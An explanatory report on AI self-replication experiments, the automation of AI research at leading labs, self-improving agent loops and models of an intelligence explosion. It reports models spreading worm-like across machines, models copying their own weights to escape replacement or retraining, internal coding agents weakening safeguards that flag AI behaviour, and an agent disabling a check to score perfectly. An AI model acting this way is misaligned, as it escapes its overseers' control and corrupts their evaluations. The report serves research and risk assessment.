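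The experiment that attracted the most attention used 15 Android television boxes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model the researchers had chosen, a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4. So they split the model into 15 pieces, one for each box. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing its results to the next, so the calculation for every token had to go through all 15 boxes in turn.

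The model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens per second, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes, and an agent that has to write 100,000 tokens to break into and set up a new machine would need three days. This fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a replicator would take days to double in number. The researchers divided and installed the model themselves, so the experiment shows that a fairly capable model can run on this hardware, but not that a model could install itself there.

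Another experiment tested the installation step. Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, try to get Llama 3.1 8B running on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight. They consider this important because conventional malware fails on devices its author did not plan for, whereas a model can read the error messages and adjust. This was not self-replication either, because Qwen installed a different model.

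When the small model could read notes from earlier attempts, its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. This result also matters for whether such systems could evolve. Zhou and Freeman let the model consult a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, but this did not help. According to 华尔街见闻, the small model could not come up with useful questions when it got stuck.

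A third experiment tested the full sequence on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed a worm on one of them, and it had to find the others, copy itself over and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the remaining one. The smaller open-weight models could do individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Here too, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B.

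### Kurtzer's objections and the year-end forecast

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusion. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan reports Kurtzer's view that Anthropic had "engineered" the test to succeed and still had not shown what its headline claimed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects objections from other critics, who added that the controlling model was not running on the devices.

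These objections are not equally strong. The explicit instruction matters little if the worry is a worm that a person releases, because that person would give the same instruction. The missing login makes the test easier, and *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) notes that the tests also removed some security steps. But a missing login is less unrealistic for cheap television boxes than for company servers. Kimwolf, a network made up largely of such boxes and cheap routers, included more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems", and malware can spread through badly protected devices without a language model.

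The most serious point is that the controlling model, GLM-5.2, is far too large to run on a television box. If it directs the spread from elsewhere, its operator can stop the spread by switching it off, and the Llama copies left behind are much less capable. A self-sufficient replicator would need a model that is both small enough to run on the devices and good enough to do the whole job. Anthropic has shown these two requirements met separately, by different models. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) likewise notes that the models had separate roles and that the research does not demonstrate a fully autonomous worm in the wild.

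Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open-weight models have improved. They estimated that models with 30 billion weights or fewer would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, with small replicators possible soon after. These estimates assume that progress continues at its past rate and that skill at the simplified task carries over to real devices.

Some evidence on the forecast was already available when they made it. Qwen3.6-27B is below the 30-billion-parameter limit, and Air and colleagues had seen it break into machines and copy itself three times in a row that May. Guan and colleagues had a single-GPU model spreading for a week. So models of this size can carry out the full sequence of steps, given a good GPU and a suitable harness. Nobody has shown this on hardware that produces one token every two or three seconds, where every mistake wastes hours. A fair test of the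 forecast would let a small model run on the boxes and install itself on new ones without help from a larger model.

Even a successful replicator of this kind would not have much computing power. If it took over all of Kimwolf's two million devices and needed 15 for each copy, about 133,000 copies could run at once. The researchers estimate that together these would produce only about as much text as 40 H100s. Reaching that size would take 21 doublings, or about two months at one doubling every three days, if nobody intervened. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to secure devices but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Even if copies could spread, they might not survive a determined effort to remove them.

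### Agents that copy only their text files

An agent can avoid the problem of large files by leaving the weights behind. OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, stores an agent's instructions, personality and memories as ordinary text and sends them to a model that usually runs on a company's servers. The Alignment Forum essay *personality self replicators* puts the size of these text files at about 50 KB. That is 270,000 times smaller than a 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, and the files would cross a 1-gigabit link in less than a thousandth of a second. A personality self-replicator, as the essay uses the term, is an agent that spreads by copying such files to new machines and renting access to a model that someone else runs.

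Most of the obstacles in the earlier experiments then disappear. A cheap computer without a GPU can run the harness. Nobody has to get weights out of a company's servers, so the safeguards that some developers have introduced against weight theft do not apply. Because the rented model can be the best on the market, the copy may be far more capable than any model that could run on a television box.

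However, the copy depends on its supplier. Somebody has to pay for every token, and the company that runs the model can read the requests and close the account. For that reason, Pan and colleagues would not count this as self-replication. But a copy that loses one supplier could move to another, since any capable model can read the files. Some suppliers would run open-weight models, which no single developer controls. The copies without GPUs in Guan and colleagues' worm worked in much the same way, except that they used a model on a hijacked machine instead of paying for one.

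Moltbunker was a project that promised agents like these somewhere to run. According to the essay, it is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but it is plausible that a working equivalent will appear within a year. Text can also spread between AI systems without an agent. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi in which a piece of text copied itself from one AI-powered application to another. The text was more like a chain letter than a copied agent, because it had no memory or goals of its own.

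A personality self-replicator mainly needs money and an account, and the tests of weight copying barely cover either. An agent that was poor at installing models but good at earning money might do better as a personality self-replicator than Opus 4.6 would.

### Do they do it unasked?

The replication experiments by Air, Guan, Zhou and their colleagues all began with an instruction to spread, so they measured whether AI systems can copy themselves, not whether they tend to do it unasked. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested 21 agents without any such instruction. They gave the agents realistic work, such as keeping a service running as its workload changed. The agents could easily make another copy because they had access to a cluster of machines under Kubernetes, standard software for running many copies of a program. Air and colleagues report that more than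 half of the agents attempted to replicate when under pressure.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because starting extra copies is the normal way to handle a heavy workload on such a cluster, and the software exists for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent made more copies than the job needed, and how many more. Making too many copies can waste money without meaning that an agent has gone rogue. The copies also stayed on machines that the operator controlled, and the agents did not have to break into anything to make them.

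The result does show that an agent can multiply without wanting to survive, as long as extra copies seem to help with its task and it has no clear limit on how many it may make. An agent that did this with access to a company's credit card could quickly run up a large bill.

Other researchers have seen attempts that look more like self-preservation. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a different model would replace them. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, it copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Both teams had designed their scenarios to provoke this behaviour. The difference between Greenblatt and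 colleagues' two conditions suggests that the behaviour depends on the information the model has about its situation.

Britain's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60%. This is the best evidence that today's systems do not generally try to spread. But tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model tried to copy itself once in every 10,000 tasks, a thousand test runs would have about a 90% chance of showing no attempts. At the same rate, a million tasks a day in ordinary use would produce around a hundred attempts. Most of those would presumably fail, since few ordinary tasks give a model access to its own weights or to a spare GPU.

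How often a model refuses is another clue to its propensities, and Air and colleagues' results are mixed. When they told models to break into a machine and install a copy, the refusal rate rose across the three GPT releases, from 6% to 33% and then 56%. Across the three Claude releases, it rose from 0% to 14%, then fell to 10% for Opus 4.6, the most successful model. The test was authorised, so a model that complied was not necessarily misbehaving.

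Air and colleagues think current systems may lack any lasting motivation to replicate, but they expect training to encourage one. Developers increasingly train agents on long tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish a long task if it stays running and has plenty of resources. The replication tests cannot show whether this training produces a general drive to survive or only persistence within the task. A leading model that did develop such a drive would also have to get its own weights off its developer's servers, which neither Air and colleagues nor Zhou and Freeman asked any model to attempt.

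## How much of the making of new models has been handed over to AI systems?

At the leading AI companies, AI systems now write most of the code behind new models and run many of the experiments, while people still choose what to work on, judge the results and decide what to release. The share of work handed over depends on how it is measured. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also has a broader index of how much of its research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

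### From goals to release

A training pipeline is the series of steps that ends in a tested and released model. The table shows roughly how it has changed at the leading companies.

| Stage | In 2023 | What AI systems do now | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | People did nearly all of it | Suggest ideas and next steps | Priorities, and which ideas get resources |
| Data | People chose sources and wrote many example answers | Filter text, write examples, build practice tasks | What the data should teach |
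| Code | People typed it, with snippets from chatbots | Write most of it | What to build |
| Experiments | People designed and ran them | Design and run them towards a set goal | Which questions are worth the compute |
| Training runs | Engineers watched for crashes | Monitor runs, find faults, test repairs | How large a run to start, and when to stop it |
| Grading | People compared answers, with some help from models | Grade most answers, along with ordinary software | The standard for a good answer |
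| Testing | People wrote the tests and read the results | Run tests, sort results, review code | What result is good enough |
| Release | Managers decided | Prepare and repair the software for it | Whether to release |

Developers began using AI systems early to prepare training data and grade answers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Llama 2 judged which web pages were good enough to train its successor, and how Meta's models wrote more than 2.7 million programming examples for later training. In reinforcement learning, the grades determine what a model learns. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers and pick the less harmful one, following principles written by people. For programming and mathematics, software can often check the answers. People read very few of these answers, so a loophole in a test can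 affect what a model learns before anyone notices it.

AI systems also help keep training runs going. According to *The Recursive Loop*, a chapter of an online book, OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose failures in its tests. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

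Goal-setting has changed least. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the output of the company's agents into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents produced more of every kind in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. This measure may understate the agents' influence, since a decision that occupies a team for months can fit in one sentence. The Rundown AI reports that by November, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they had discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

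Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing what to try next. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This selection favoured the models, because the researcher had chosen badly each time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

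### How people hand over work without deciding to

Nobody at these companies had to decide to hand over the research. Each researcher just has to decide, many times a day, whether to give a task to an agent. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, an agent completes it with probability p, and describing the task and checking the result takes c hours. If the person has to start from scratch whenever the agent fails, delegating saves time on average when

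p × T > c.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Even though the agents fail more often than they succeed, delegating a three-hour task to one can therefore save time on average, provided that describing the task and checking the result takes less than about 83 minutes. In March the limit was about 41 minutes.

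The volume of delegated work has risen quickly. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use, at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. For the median researcher, it rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

Then checking takes up more and more of people's time. At Anthropic, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. When the company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, which engineers had missed. The reviewer would have missed the rest, but people who can't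 keep up with the code have little choice but to rely on it.

Agents that can change a company's code may also be able to change the software that supervises them. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Returning to the old way of working also becomes harder. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers asked AI agents instead, and one team ended its office hours. An Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been working on.

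The handover can continue even if researchers think it is unwise, because each of them still saves time by delegating the next task. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily at the same time as OpenAI published its September account of accelerating research.

### What agents can do when people set the goal

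Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is and does not mean that real training would run 52 times as fast. The increase from 3 to 52 times on the same test is better evidence of progress than the 52-times result alone.

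In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored solutions on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other.

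Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as many. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents a clear score to raise. Anthropic adds that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". The agents found a method that did very well on the chosen test, but a company would need one that works on the models it sells.

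Research is harder for AI agents when there is no clear score to raise. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an evaluation in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, found that leading agents still struggle with such work. The newsletter's writers have a well-known position in the debate about self-improving AI, so they recruited collaborators who did not all share their views and discussed their own possible biases in the paper. They call the findings tentative and want to test more cases and newer models.

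### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's figures

EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time in October, up from 13% in March.

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers delegate. As OpenAI acknowledges, they may rise even if the agents don't improve, because researchers may learn which tasks to keep for themselves. They could also understate improvement if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Staff therefore value the agents highly, though the trade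 was hypothetical.

Google DeepMind was much more cautious in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the above-trend score of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to extra compute and organisational investment.

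The 88% is compatible with Anthropic's figure of more than 80%, because the same change can count both as AI-written and as one that needed a person. This happens when an engineer asks an agent for a change and then corrects what it writes.

In an interview that appeared on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is consistent with people steering 88% of the changes. His claim is harder to reconcile with the absence of a significant speed-up. AI may have helped the lab release models more often without making them improve faster overall, or the situation may have changed within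 a few weeks. The October account deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it relied on measurements.

### Why code counts and self-estimates overstate the handover

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When code becomes easier to produce, people ask for code they would not have bothered to write before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but no one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were useful but did not save Anthropic four years of work. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of the extra code has very little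 value.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that faster coding can increase the total amount of code only so much if the other parts of research are a strict bottleneck. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding, and each result still needs the same amount of code and other work. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could produce twice as many results and twice as much code. For instantaneous coding alone to produce eight times as much code, coding must previously have taken seven-eighths of the day, which is unlikely for a researcher. If it took less, an eightfold increase means that the other work also became faster or that each result now comes with more code. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

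Running time is an even weaker measure because it includes hours in which an agent makes no progress. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" of eight hours each for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours of running time, added up over many agents working at once.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that its results were of little use for judging overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. In a 2025 trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues at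 METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at estimating their effect.

Success rates have their own weakness, because AI systems often judge whether the work succeeded. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful if a copy of Claude decides the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. If engineers check less carefully, they will make fewer corrections and the success rate will rise.

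### METR's outside assessment

METR tried to avoid these problems by measuring the models instead of the work that went into them. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

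Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

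In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. By that rule, METR's result makes the staff's fourfold estimate look less exaggerated than it did in March, although staff had better models by October.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models Anthropic has not released.

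Anthropic's own statements differed too. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version, which METR read, said it might be more than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

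### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the companies' pipelines, people and agents work together, but researchers have also built small systems that improve themselves in a closed loop. One of the best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

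The system improves a coding agent's harness and leaves the weights of the underlying language model alone. It works like this:

1. The researchers start an archive containing one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent that can still edit code has some chance.
3. A language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and suggests an improvement.
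4. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. The system tests the child on a small set of coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses bug reports from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Scores rose less when the researchers kept only the newest agent, because some changes that lowered the score at first led to better agents later.

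One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by disabling the check, without solving the problem.

The large gains came from better use of a fixed model. Anthropic notes that models' scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in two years, so training better models eventually raised scores more than rewriting the harness had. The people running the experiment also chose the model, the tests and the rule for picking parents.

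Later systems have changed some of those choices. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) picks parents by how well their descendants do, because an agent's own score turned out to be a poor guide to whether it would produce good successors. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the system edit the procedure that generates its improvements, and applies the method to tasks other than coding.

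Google DeepMind has used a related loop in training its Gemini models. Its *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results and builds on the best ones. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

These loops no longer need a large laboratory. Saponati, in *research loops and self-improvement*, describes a solo project in which a coding agent repeatedly tries to improve a machine-learning program and keeps notes between attempts. He lets the agent change only some of the code files. The formula that measures the trained model's errors is in a file the agent cannot change, because an agent that could rewrite it could improve its score without training a better model.

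## Would self-improvement keep accelerating, or would it run into limits?

Better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones, but improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress keeps accelerating only if the speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty. Most published estimates suggest it would if researchers' labour is the main limit on research, but not if compute is also a limit.

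### A model of the feedback loop

Most attempts to work this out start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

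While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems do all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

growth rate of A = a constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if it is smaller.

Suppose β is 1, so each doubling of A makes further progress twice as hard. If λ is 1.2, the doubled workforce is 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as productive, which more than makes up for the difficulty, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.8, the doubled workforce is only 1.74 times as productive, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

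| Doublings | Growth in A | Months if λ = 1.2 | Months if λ = 1 | Months if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 23 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 35 | 60 | 121 |
| 20 | about a million times | 43 | 120 | 605 |

With λ = 1.2, any number of doublings takes at most about 46 months in total. With λ = 0.8, A keeps growing, but a millionfold improvement takes 50 years. Researchers usually express the balance as r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. When r is close to 1, a small error in estimating it can change the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

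*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts published estimates into this model. It uses λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months in the model, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an agent produces roughly 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. From these figures, Chan and colleagues conclude that one company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

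### Why the model breaks down

With the numbers Chan and colleagues use, A becomes infinite less than two months after progress reaches ten times its starting speed. They don't expect this to happen. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware speed is limited. Economists have also tested the model on growth of a few per cent a year, not on a workforce that multiplies within months.

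*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) identifies another problem with the model, which treats improvement as continuous even though an AI system has to finish a better version before that version can start helping. Ord calls the time needed to finish a version the generation time. If it has a minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and A stays finite however much each round adds. In the λ = 1.2 example, the sixth doubling takes three months, and a large training run can already take that long.

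But a minimum generation time doesn't rule out very fast growth. If A starts at 2 and each round adds A² to it, it grows to 6, then 42, then 1,806. So the practical issue is how far software can improve before it approaches a limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They assume that efficiency could rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. Even the low end of that range is a millionfold improvement, which is the last row of the table.

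### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated in 2024 that r was around 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and computer chess. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses this figure but treats one of the numbers behind it as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from the same work that returns may be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

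In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared software progress with the number of research papers in three fields. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval was entirely above 1 only for language models, at 1.07 to 3.21. It was 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

Paper counts are a crude measure of effort. For instance, language models use "residual connections", an idea inspired by computer vision work that a count of language papers would miss. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025, and got a value just under 1.

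The estimates may also be too high because software and compute improved together. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones, so some of what looks like software progress may have depended on more compute. But the estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run and count the number of AI researchers but not their ability. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

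Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether acceleration is already self-sustaining, meaning it would continue without more people or compute. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Making the software 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. With r at about 1, acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

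Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Claude made Anthropic staff four times as productive, as they reported, and the earlier model gave them no benefit, then each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably too high, and conclude that the self-improvement loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

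The conclusion depends on how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that its efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate that it increases tenfold. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, which even the 9% would exceed. Research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

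METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the company's computing power was growing too, so this doesn't settle whether self-improvement would keep accelerating or run into limits.

### Compute for experiments

A company with 20 million AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Without more processors, adding researchers would leave less compute for each one.

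Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of AI research spending. In a standard economic model, this means doubling researchers alone has a third of the effect of doubling both researchers and compute. All their estimates of r then fall by two-thirds, to below 1.

Another common formula puts a ceiling on the speed-up. Its parameter ρ describes how well researchers can substitute for compute, and more negative values mean they substitute less well. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Tom Davidson, calculates that if ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. With equal weight on researchers and compute, the ceiling is about 6 times if ρ is −0.4 and about 1,000 times if it is −0.1. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ, so the formula can support almost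 any conclusion.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can run ten times as many experiments of the old size on the same hardware. But it will probably also use the gain to train a more ambitious model. If useful experiments have to grow in step with that model, the company can't run any more of them than before.

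The crucial unknown is therefore how much researchers can learn from small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test, which favours the sceptics. Chan and colleagues answer that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and that AI researchers might find better ways to do this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover, which would test the question much more directly than the historical data can.

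### Chips and electricity

More chips would ease the shortage, and AI companies are buying them quickly. The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Better models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This second feedback loop is slower, because factories, data centres and power supplies take years to build.

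Local opposition can further slow the construction of data centres. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled after residents objected. Anthropic accepts that a shortage of chips or energy could stall progress, but considers this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet.

### Slow tests, data and research judgement

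Some steps, such as long training runs, take time no matter how many researchers there are. A company can partly avoid this wait by improving an existing model with further training or a better harness, but it is unclear how far this can go. Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

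Learning from automatic checks can make up for this in programming, mathematics and parts of AI research, but a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid acceleration is more likely in tasks that are easy to check than across everything people do. This could still be dangerous, because finding and exploiting security flaws is easy to check.

Even within AI research, agents may accelerate only some of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cut the compute for one of them to almost nothing, the total would fall by only about half. Efficiency would then stop improving unless AI could also improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

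Research judgement, such as deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach, could set a similar limit. If people still had to do 5% of the work at their present speed, research could go at most 20 times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also thinks judgement may be just another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

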